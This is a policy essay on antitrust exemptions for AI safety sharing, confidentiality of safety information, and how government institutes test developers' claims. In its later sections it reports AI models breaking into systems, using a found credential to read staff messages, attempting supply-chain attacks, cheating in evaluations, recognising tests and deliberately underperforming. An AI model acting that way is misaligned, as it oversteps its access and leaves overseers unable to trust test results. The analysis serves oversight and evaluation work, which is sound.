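The comparison supports the part of the bill that covers sharing. A jailbreak resembles a software flaw, and a developer that reports one to its rivals gives up no more independence than a bank that warns other banks about a virus. Just Security concedes that the 2015 Act may not have legalized much conduct that was illegal before. On this view, the Act mainly gave companies certainty, which let them act faster. In November 2026, 35 business associations gave the same reason for asking Congress to keep the Act, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The associations represent companies that the Act protects, so their support is unsurprising, but their point about speed is plausible.

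The 2015 Act is no precedent for the part of the AI bill that covers delays. Under the Act, companies may warn one another about an attack, but they may not agree to stop selling software until they have fixed it. The Act also expressly bars them from exchanging customer lists or plans for future competition. The AI bill, though modeled on the Act, omits both from its list of forbidden exchanges. It probably has to, since companies cannot coordinate a delay without discussing their plans.

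Congress also set the 2015 Act to expire after ten years unless renewed. The AI bill has no end date, although AI changes much faster than computer security did. A limit of three or four years would let lawmakers see how companies had used the exemption before making it permanent.

### An uncertain place in the defence bill

Supporters hoped to pass the exemption in the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for half a century. Reports in September differed on how far they had got. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year, although the headline describes them only as seeking one.

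Anything the senators had secured was not yet law. The Senate failed to start debating its version of the defence bill on 14 July and still had not done so in early November. By then, negotiators were working towards a single text with the House. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, they had not released it by 4 December, so it was still unclear whether the exemption had survived.

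If the bill has not passed by January, when the present Congress ends and all unpassed bills lapse, its sponsors will need to start again. Democrats will then hold both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The idea could still survive, because the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) had nine sponsors from both parties, including Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, who also worked together on the draft Great American AI Act.

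### Model copying and the case for protection

The Law Reform Institute, which drew up a similar proposal in 2025 and advised the bill's sponsors, relies mainly on the example of distillation. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a strong model's answers to a large number of questions. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models. Earlier in 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each said that Chinese developers were using deceptive means to distill American models on an industrial scale.

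The copied model may lack the safeguards of the original, and once its weights are published, no company can watch for misuse and block it. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable while developing Kimi K3. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between four and six months. Chinese developers also do good research of their own, so copying does not explain the whole change.

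Each developer sees only the questions sent to its own models, so someone who spreads the work across several companies may look like an ordinary customer to each. The Center for a New American Security has suggested that developers compare account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and coded versions of the questions. But Meserole said the forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of competition law.

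Meserole's testimony is the best evidence that the law is stopping something useful. There is some reason to doubt it, because he runs a body whose members would gain from an exemption. But these companies have an obvious commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying their models, and none of them need be embarrassed to admit that someone tried. Unwillingness is therefore a poor explanation for why they don't discuss a problem that costs all of them money.

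Distillation is also an awkward case because stopping it protects sales as well as safety. If OpenAI and Google agreed to close a suspected copier's accounts, they might protect the country from a dangerous model, but they would also be jointly refusing to serve a competitor. The bill requires a significant threat to national security, which should exclude a small American start-up that trains a harmless writing tool on their models' answers. However, companies would have an incentive to exaggerate the threat.

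Government could do part of this work. In October two of the exemption bill's House sponsors introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have NIST work with companies on voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*). Companies could learn from the standards what to look for, but Google, for example, would still need another way to find out that an account it was serving had just been caught at Anthropic.

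### Who wants an exemption

Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver so that developers can coordinate on safety without risking accusations of collusion, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Google supports the July bill. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, John Connell, its vice-president for government affairs, welcomed clear rules for sharing threat intelligence and working on common standards. Lehane of OpenAI sees no need for a waiver. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without one, which gives his view some support.

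By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). The breadth of that request may explain why officials have been so hostile even to the seemingly modest request to share warnings.

Ferguson said in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He worries that large companies could write demanding rules together and then use the cost of those rules to keep newcomers out. His predecessor, Lina Khan, a Biden appointee, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that companies can make safe products without coordinating and that the law already permits genuine safety work. Woodward offered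 a meeting to any developer with a specific concern. According to a law-firm briefing on Mondaq that compiles these statements, the officials are sceptical of an exemption but leave room for properly designed cooperation.

Ferguson and Khan seldom agree, so their agreement here is striking. Their argument is strong when applied to shared warnings, which probably need no exemption. Kanter's point about safe products is less convincing when companies are racing, because a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't, leaving the world no safer.

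Congress, rather than the companies, could set the pace of AI development after a public debate, and would answer to voters for the result. American courts protect joint lobbying from competition claims, so a developer that believes everyone should slow down can join its competitors in asking for a law. But Congress may take years, and the companies might need an agreement next month.

Smaller companies are divided over an exemption. Some share the fear that it would strengthen the largest developers, and Gomez of Cohere has called the larger companies a cartel. But the Association for Competitive Technology, which represents many small software firms, supports the bill. Just Security argues that a start-up gains more than Google from a clear rule, since the start-up can't afford a long legal review of each conversation. Both positions can be right, because a clear rule on warnings would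 help small developers, while letting a few large ones agree on release dates could hurt the small ones badly.

Most contributors to the Chamber's panel rejected an exemption and thought guidance would be useful. Some wanted quick answers to requests for business review letters. One preferred guidance because agencies can change or withdraw it more easily than Congress can amend a law, and another called for regulating the developers before anything goes wrong. The panel was a small group of competition specialists, so their views are better evidence about the law than about what AI safety needs.

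Agency guidance would do little to protect companies from private lawsuits. Courts may find the agencies' views persuasive but don't have to follow them. One private suit already alleges a conspiracy to slow AI development, and even a claim that fails can be expensive to defend.

### Fear of the law or unwillingness

Whether a company could safely publish the information helps distinguish these explanations. Competition law gives a company little reason not to publish an account of its own accident, because doing so involves no agreement with a rival. If it keeps quiet anyway, the cause is probably embarrassment, commercial advantage or fear of some other kind of lawsuit.

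An exemption would not end a good deal of the silence, because competition law does not cause it. The law did not stop Google from announcing that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems. It also does not stop the Frontier Model Forum from publishing how many warnings its members exchange, or a developer from posting a new safety method online, as developers sometimes do.

Fear of the law better explains a company's reluctance to share information when it must go to rivals but can't safely be made public, such as working jailbreaks or the account details of people copying a model. Even so, the six members of the forum have managed to exchange jailbreaks under existing law. Meserole describes members avoiding the subject of distillation altogether. Their lawyers would have the strongest grounds for objecting if the companies proposed a joint delay.

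The two explanations can also work together. In the earlier invented example, a warning was worth $1 million to the company that held it. Suppose its lawyers see a 1% chance of losing a lawsuit over sharing the warning, with damages of $50 million that the court would triple. The expected legal cost is $1.5 million, so the company keeps quiet. An exemption that removed this cost would lead the company to share if embarrassment and lost advantage cost it less than $1 million, but would make no difference if they cost it $3 million.

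An exemption would probably increase sharing where companies already have most of the motive they need, especially sharing to counter model copying. Agencies could settle much of the doubt about sharing flaws and test methods by issuing guidance, without waiting for Congress. I would be much more hesitant to protect agreements on release dates, because that is where companies have the most to gain from describing a commercial decision as a safety measure.

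A government institute can give urgent warnings while avoiding much of the competition-law problem. UK AISI already examines several developers' models under separate arrangements. If it finds a jailbreak that works on all of them, it can tell each company separately, without any company having to discuss its plans with a rival.

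## Proprietary information and who may see it

UK AISI can pass a warning between rival companies only if they first let it examine their models. Before agreeing, each company will want to know who else might learn what the institute sees.

### What safety work reveals

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its safety work from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may see saved copies of models from different stages of training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers. Material like this can give away several kinds of secret:

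- Training methods: Maienza, in *Trade secrets in the AI era*, writes that an AI system's competitive edge often lies in how its developer trained it and not in the source code.
- Unreleased abilities: a test score for an unfinished model tells a rival how far ahead the company is and roughly what it will sell next.
- The design of safeguards: a tester who wants to judge a filter needs to know what it looks for, and an attacker could use the same description to get past it.
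- Known weaknesses: a developer's list of unrepaired faults is a list of ways to attack its products.
- Customer data: companies catch misuse partly by examining what customers ask their models, and those customers may not want strangers reading their conversations.

### Three reasons for secrecy

A company may keep information secret because it is worth money, would help an attacker, or would embarrass the company or get it sued.

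Model designs are the clearest example of commercially valuable information. In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Rivals would pay a lot to learn how such a design works, so a company can reasonably keep it from them. But a model whose reasoning nobody can follow is also a safety problem, and that is a good reason to show the design to an institute in confidence.

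Rival developers should hear immediately about a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, because it may work on their models too. The public should not see the wording, at least until developers have fixed the flaw.

A company that expects lawsuits has a motive to share as little as possible about its accidents. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reported. But the public has a stronger claim to know about a company's accidents than any of its other secrets. Lawmakers could encourage early warnings by limiting their use as evidence against the sender, without letting the company hide the accident itself.

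| | Rivals | Government institute | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable model design | Withhold | Show in confidence | Publish its effect on safety, not the design |
| Working jailbreak | Warn at once | Show in confidence | Withhold the wording until developers fix the flaw, or longer |
| Record of accidents | Share the lessons | Show in full | Publish, without customer data or attack details |

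A single document often contains dangerous information, trade secrets and embarrassing facts. A report on a break-in by AI agents might describe a new attack, a secret training method and a manager who ignored a warning. The company can cite the attack to justify blacking out a page that also describes the manager's mistake. Anyone who allows redactions should therefore ask for a reason for each one.

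### Rivals and trade secret law

A company that shares a method with a rival risks losing its lead. Trade secret law offers some protection. The US Department of Justice quotes a traditional American definition that covers any formula, pattern, device or compilation of information that gives a business an advantage over competitors who don't know it. Both the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and the EU's trade secrets directive also require the owner to make reasonable efforts to keep the information secret.

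Trade secret law protects information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so lawyers are cautious even when the researchers on both sides trust each other. A developer that emails a training method to a competitor without confidentiality terms may lose the right to sue when someone else uses it. If the competitor signs a confidentiality agreement first, the method can remain a trade secret.

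The protection is limited because a rival is allowed to use a method it discovers independently, and a developer would struggle to prove that a competitor's model improved because of one conversation. Companies therefore have good reason to withhold their most valuable methods even when they have a contract.

### What an institute must disclose on request

An institute doesn't sell models, so a company risks less by sharing a secret with it than with a competitor. The company still has to worry about hackers, institute staff who later join a competitor, and freedom of information law, which lets people request government records.

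In the United States, Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential business information that they obtain from others. From 1974 the leading test of "confidential" was whether disclosure would substantially harm the company's competitive position or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019, in a case about a newspaper's request for food-stamp sales at individual shops. The vote was 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information* now tells agencies to ask three questions:

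1. Does the company customarily keep the information private? If not, it is not confidential.
2. Did the government promise, expressly or by implication, to keep it private? If so, it is confidential.
3. If the government made no promise, did it indicate that it would publish the information? If it did, the company normally can't expect secrecy. If the government said nothing, the information is confidential.

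Under the new standard, a company no longer needs to show that publishing its information would hurt it. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had defended the old standard as workable and a fair balance between disclosure and secrecy.

The 2019 ruling probably changed less for CAISI than for agencies that can compel companies to hand over information. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that an influential appeals court had already protected voluntary submissions in 1992, as long as the company did not customarily publish the information. Developers give CAISI their models voluntarily. If Congress made testing compulsory, the ruling would matter much more, because under the old test a company had to show that disclosing compelled information would do some harm.

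Exemption 4 covers information the government obtains from someone else, so it applies less clearly to CAISI's own test results. Officials could still withhold results that would reveal a company's secrets, or classify findings about cyberattacks.

British law has a similar effect. UK AISI is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Section 41 exempts information that the institute received in confidence, if publishing it would let someone sue for breach of confidence. Section 43 exempts trade secrets and information likely to damage commercial interests, but officials must still release it unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Another exemption covers national security. It is therefore easier to argue that the public needs to know under the British system than under Exemption 4, although a developer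 can make this harder by supplying material under a strict promise of confidence.

Neither country's law lets people demand the Frontier Model Forum's private records. Government institutes have an advantage for people outside the industry, who can request their records, although many requests for the most interesting ones will fail.

### Confidentiality under the EU's AI Act

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. Recital 167 says that everyone involved in applying the Act should do the same.

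In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies. Authorities may request only what is "strictly necessary", a phrase the Act doesn't define, while a company can often cause delay just by claiming confidentiality. He contrasts this with a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on credit scoring. The ruling held that an authority or court, rather than the company, must decide case by case whether trade secrets outweigh a person's right to an explanation.

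Gauci also says the Act fails to distinguish between disclosing information to the public and disclosing it to a regulator in confidence. That seems wrong for general-purpose models. Margoni and King (2026) describe separate layers of information for authorities, companies that build on a model, and the public, with more sensitive information going to a smaller audience. The public receives a summary of the training content.

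His complaint about delay was stronger in 2025 than it is now. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission specify the access it wants and set a deadline. That access may include the model's weights and everything the provider's own employees can see. For other AI systems, which national authorities supervise, his complaint may still be fair.

### The public and California's redaction rule

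Publication carries the most risk, because a company cannot limit who reads a document or take it back. A company that must publish therefore needs permission to leave things out. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and reports on new models. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing what it protects, and keep the full text for five years.

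Embarrassment is not a listed reason for withholding information, but the developer makes the first decision about what to withhold. A reader can't tell whether a claimed "trade secret" is a valuable method or an ignored warning. Reports of critical safety incidents go to a state office and are exempt from California's public records law, so the public may never see them.

### Showing a secret without giving it away

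The simplest way to protect shared information is a contract that restricts what the recipient may do with it, like the one among the Frontier Model Forum's members. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes some of the company's agreements with outside testers, one of which requires secrecy for two years or for as long as the information remains a trade secret. Contracts are quick and cheap, which suits an urgent warning, but a breach can be very hard to notice.

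A company can also keep the information away from the people most likely to exploit it. A small security team could read a rival's warning, design a repair and tell the product staff only what they need to change. The European Commission applies a stricter rule when it accuses a provider of breaking the AI Act. The provider may need to see evidence containing other companies' secrets, so the Commission normally shows the unredacted files only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. These advisers can't pass the contents to their client, and they must tell the Commission if they take a job with that client or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation. Separation is harder for an AI developer, because the engineer best able to repair a flaw may also be training the next model.

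With hosted access, the tester uses the model on the developer's computers and never holds a copy of the weights, so no one can steal them from the tester. But the developer may be able to watch the test, learn the questions and train its next model to answer them. OpenAI addresses this by agreeing, where needed, not to retain a tester's data. The European Commission can order a provider to switch off logging that would record what the Commission's evaluators do.

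Secure computing can protect both sides at once. A typical version works like this:

1. The developer and the institute agree on a test program and inspect its code.
2. A sealed part of a processor loads the program, and the chip issues a signed statement identifying what it has loaded.
3. Both sides check the statement. The developer then sends its encrypted model and the institute sends its encrypted questions. Only the sealed part of the processor can decrypt them.
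4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as a score.

The developer never sees the questions, and the institute never sees the weights. But both have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have extracted secrets from earlier chips of this kind. The method also works best for a fixed test with a simple result. An investigator who wants to know why a model lied will need to read its answers, and perhaps its reasoning, which reveals much more than a test result does.

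CAISI's work with OpenMined has a similar aim. But the most ambitious outside assessments of late 2026 rely on hosted access and contracts, and the assessors work on equipment that the developers supply.

### What outside testers may publish

Companies give outside testers access more readily when they control what information is disclosed, so the terms that secure access may also keep the findings from the public. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require testers to get written approval before publishing. They also make the output of an unreleased model confidential, along with the tester's own work based on it. These terms cover unreleased versions of a model too, so if a tester examines a copy without safeguards, which OpenAI never sells, the results stay confidential even after the ordinary version launches.

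OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that no payment depends on a test's results. It lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after such a review. It doesn't say how many others it changed or blocked.

Newer agreements give testers more freedom. Anthropic let six METR employees into its offices in October 2026 and gave up any right to approve their reports, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. In November, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms of a six-week project, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a four-month one. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in more detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

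| | What the company may keep out of a report | Can the tester explain the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | Anything confidential, including output from unreleased models | The excerpts grant no such right |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Yes |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Yes |
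| METR at Anthropic | Customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture | Yes |

METR's agreement shows that a company can grant wide access without demanding a veto. But The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic told its staff not to discuss model architectures with METR because of the risk of leaks. This restriction protects valuable information, but new architectures may make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and outside evaluators ought to examine that.

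Anthropic gives other assessors less generous terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of access. SecureBio, at the lowest level, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Some control makes sense when a report could help someone make a weapon, but Anthropic could forbid the dangerous details without being able to veto the whole report.

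The ban on discussing internal-only models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and the breaches during Irregular's tests showed that a model can do harm before it is released. The full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody besides the company's managers will read them. A government institute could receive the same unredacted report and tell the public whether the redactions were justified.

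Apollo can publish an employee's claim, such as an engineer's statement that managers ignored a warning, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Readers would then know that something was missing, but they might have little idea how serious it was.

Testers may also censor themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies it assessed. According to a comment posted under the report, one of its footnotes says that companies could leave the exercise silently, that METR set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, and that it left out some unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure standards.

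A document without redactions can still be impossible to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in the company's risk report. But the risk report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published, including internal tests.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access also depends on employees who are willing to talk. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, in a case that included work with an outside evaluator, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. One of them, Tomek Korbak, talked to METR as part of his job. He said OpenAI had told him he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI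 risks* (2026) reported.

It has not been established that any of the three gave METR confidential information. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside safety researcher. One of the three said the company's investigators had named Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns and that it found a breach of trust beyond what they had described in an open letter. OpenAI has not given the details an outsider would need to judge this.

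Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. If he is right, assessors at OpenAI may have access to the company's records but struggle to find anyone willing to explain them. Written rules on what staff may tell an assessor, and through which channels, would protect both the company's secrets and its employees.

### What UK AISI and CAISI may publish

Outsiders know more about what the two institutes have published than about the terms of their contracts. UK AISI published its cyber test of GPT-6.2 Astra although it had used a pre-release copy without the usual barriers. Under the 2025 excerpts, a private tester would have needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, so UK AISI either had better terms or got approval.

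That publication is only a weak test of the institute's independence, because evidence that a model is capable does little harm to its sales. Publishing a report that a company had released a model despite a failed safeguard would be a much better test. Some unfavourable findings reach the public through the developers' own safety reports, but the company chooses the wording.

The known obstacle to publishing CAISI's assessments is a government ban, which would have kept them from the public even if companies had agreed to full publication.

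An institute could avoid some disputes by stating, before it receives a model, what it will publish. It might promise to publish the model's name, the danger it tested for, the access it had and the overall result, while keeping jailbreaks, designs and customer data secret. In the United States, clear notice would favour disclosure under the Justice Department's third question, because a company that had received it could not normally expect secrecy for those items. But as long as access is voluntary, a company that dislikes the terms can refuse to hand over its model.

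## Whether a government institute can verify a safety claim

A developer has usually made claims about a model by the time it hands the model over, for instance that the model can't help anyone build a weapon or that its filters stop people who try. To verify a claim, an institute must check it with evidence the developer doesn't control, which is far easier for some claims than for others.

### Four kinds of claim

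Developers' safety claims fall into four kinds:

- Ability: the model can't do a particular dangerous thing, such as break into a company's network by itself.
- Safeguard: the model has a dangerous ability, but a filter or a trained refusal keeps people from using it.
- Procedure: the company did what it promised, such as running every test in its safety policy before a release.
- Behaviour: the model will act in ordinary use as it did in tests.

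| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Access the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Skilled testers try hard to get the model to do it, and it keeps failing | Queries to a copy without safeguards, and preferably the right to retrain it |
| Safeguard | Skilled attackers spend a stated time trying to get through, and fail | Queries to the version customers use, and details of how the safeguard works |
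| Procedure | Dated records agree with what the staff say | Records and staff |
| Behaviour | The model behaves well in real work, and in tests it can't tell from real work | Queries, the model's reasoning and internals, and records of its use |

If a developer supplies only the public version of a model, an institute often can't tell whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it. The difference matters because a developer that can't claim its model lacks a dangerous ability has to rely on the model's safeguards and behaviour to show that it is safe. Astra reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyber ability in September 2026, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), so OpenAI's case for releasing it rests on safeguards and behaviour.

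### Queries, internals and records

Outside testers may have any of three kinds of access:

- Queries only: they send the model questions or tasks and read what comes back. Researchers call this black-box access.
- Internals: they can also examine the model's weights and the activity inside it, and perhaps retrain it.
- Records and staff: they can read the company's training records, test results and incident reports, and question its employees.

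*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. Testers who see only its answers have to guess where its faults lie. With the weights, they can search for faults systematically, and with the company's records, they can concentrate on areas where problems have already appeared.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to fail at virology. A tester who can only query the model sees it get 300 virology questions wrong and concludes that it knows no virology. A tester who can retrain it might see its score jump after a few worked examples, which would suggest that it already had the knowledge. A tester with the training records could check whether the training data included virology.

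*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for a useful audit. A model's answers are concrete evidence about the system, and query access avoids some of the risks of letting outsiders see more. The paper also describes the results as guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which was optimistic even in 2024 and is wrong for models that can recognise a test. An institute needs query access to verify nearly every claim about a model, and for many claims it needs more.

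*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) moved the discussion from models to companies. It proposes that outside auditors with secure access to private information check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with agreed standards. It sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. These labels would be useful because "independently tested" can now mean a week of queries or months inside the company. Some of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get some of the auditing work.

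UK AISI has partial access to companies' AI systems. Developers switch off safeguards for it, and it has attacked the internal monitors that some companies use to watch their own AI. But AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the institute had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of whether models mention cheating in their written reasoning, because it lacked full access to that reasoning.

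### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose a model misbehaves with the same probability p every time someone uses it, and each test is a fair sample of real use. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Clean tests | Failure rate not ruled out | Failures this allows in a million uses |
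|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

A single failure along the way raises the last requirement from about 300,000 tests to about 474,000.

An institute can afford 300,000 tests if each is a short question that a computer can grade, but long tasks cost much more. In UK AISI's hardest cyber test, a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and 300,000 would cost about $50 million, or five years of CAISI's regular budget.

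A small test can easily miss a serious problem. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI simulated 54,218 tasks from its internal coding work, and its monitors flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra found a password-like credential and used it to read staff messages. Astra's rate is about 1 in 1,600. An institute that ran 300 of these tasks would have an 83% chance of seeing no serious misbehaviour from Astra and a 67% chance of seeing none from Sol, so it would probably miss the difference between them.

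The formula also assumes that nobody is looking for the failures. That is reasonable for accidents but not for jailbreaks, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a filter, someone who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Dangerous abilities

An institute needs far fewer tests to show that a model has an ability, because one clear success can be enough.

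In April 2026 UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind Project Glasswing. The test was partly a check on Anthropic's publicity, since sceptics thought the company was exaggerating what the model could do, as Epoch AI recounts. In short exercises that involved getting into a system and retrieving hidden text, the model succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. It also attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

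Three successes in ten attempts are good evidence that the model could attack a small, badly defended network. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say how it would do against a well-defended one. With only ten attempts, the success rate is also very uncertain, and the result is consistent with anything from about 7% to 65%.

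Small differences between models' scores mean even less. UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview's own score had changed by more than that 2.8-point gap since the April report.

A model's failures on a test are less reliable evidence of its abilities than its successes. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulation of an attack on industrial equipment. The institute warned at the time that the failure was little evidence of how the model would perform against industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to pass through first. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of the model finished the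 simulation in three of ten attempts a month later.

UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy to address the weaknesses of The Last Ones. The new network is better protected and has no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute predicted no model released in 2026 would get through. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, which means a success rate of at least 78% under those conditions, at 95% confidence.

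Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the test network had automated protection but no security staff, and that a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

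UK AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Researchers call this extra help uplift, and for many weapons it matters more than what a model can do alone. They are still working out how to measure it. In late November, the American institute asked for public comments on a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest published case of an institute checking a developer's own numbers. DeepSeek's results put the model level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI chose its nine tests, which covered five fields, before seeing the results. On a private programming test that DeepSeek could not have prepared for, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI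 also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so the gap is unlikely to come from an error in running the model.

CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test its model because the weights are public. But CAISI has an interest in the results, since its official duties include assessing foreign competition and helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Fixing the tests in advance stopped CAISI from picking favourable results afterwards, but CAISI still chose the tests. CAISI (2026) later rated another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, about equal to GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier.

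In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, which involves attacking a weakly defended network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It finished once in ten attempts, which is enough to disprove a claim that it can't attack such a network. On 41 real software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. The institutes could run only a few tests because of how the model was hosted, and they based its overall cyber rating on a single set of tasks.

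### Safeguards

Institutes have been good at disproving safeguard claims. By December 2025 UK AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Between generations of models, the time its staff needed to find a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request rose from minutes to several hours, which the government called a 40-fold improvement.

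The hours of skilled work needed to jailbreak a model are a better measure than a pass or a fail. They give customers and officials an idea of who could get through and allow comparisons over time. But more skilled attackers may need less time, and once someone publishes a jailbreak, everyone else needs almost none. OpenAI says it retests Astra against known jailbreaks, which guards against old attacks but not new ones.

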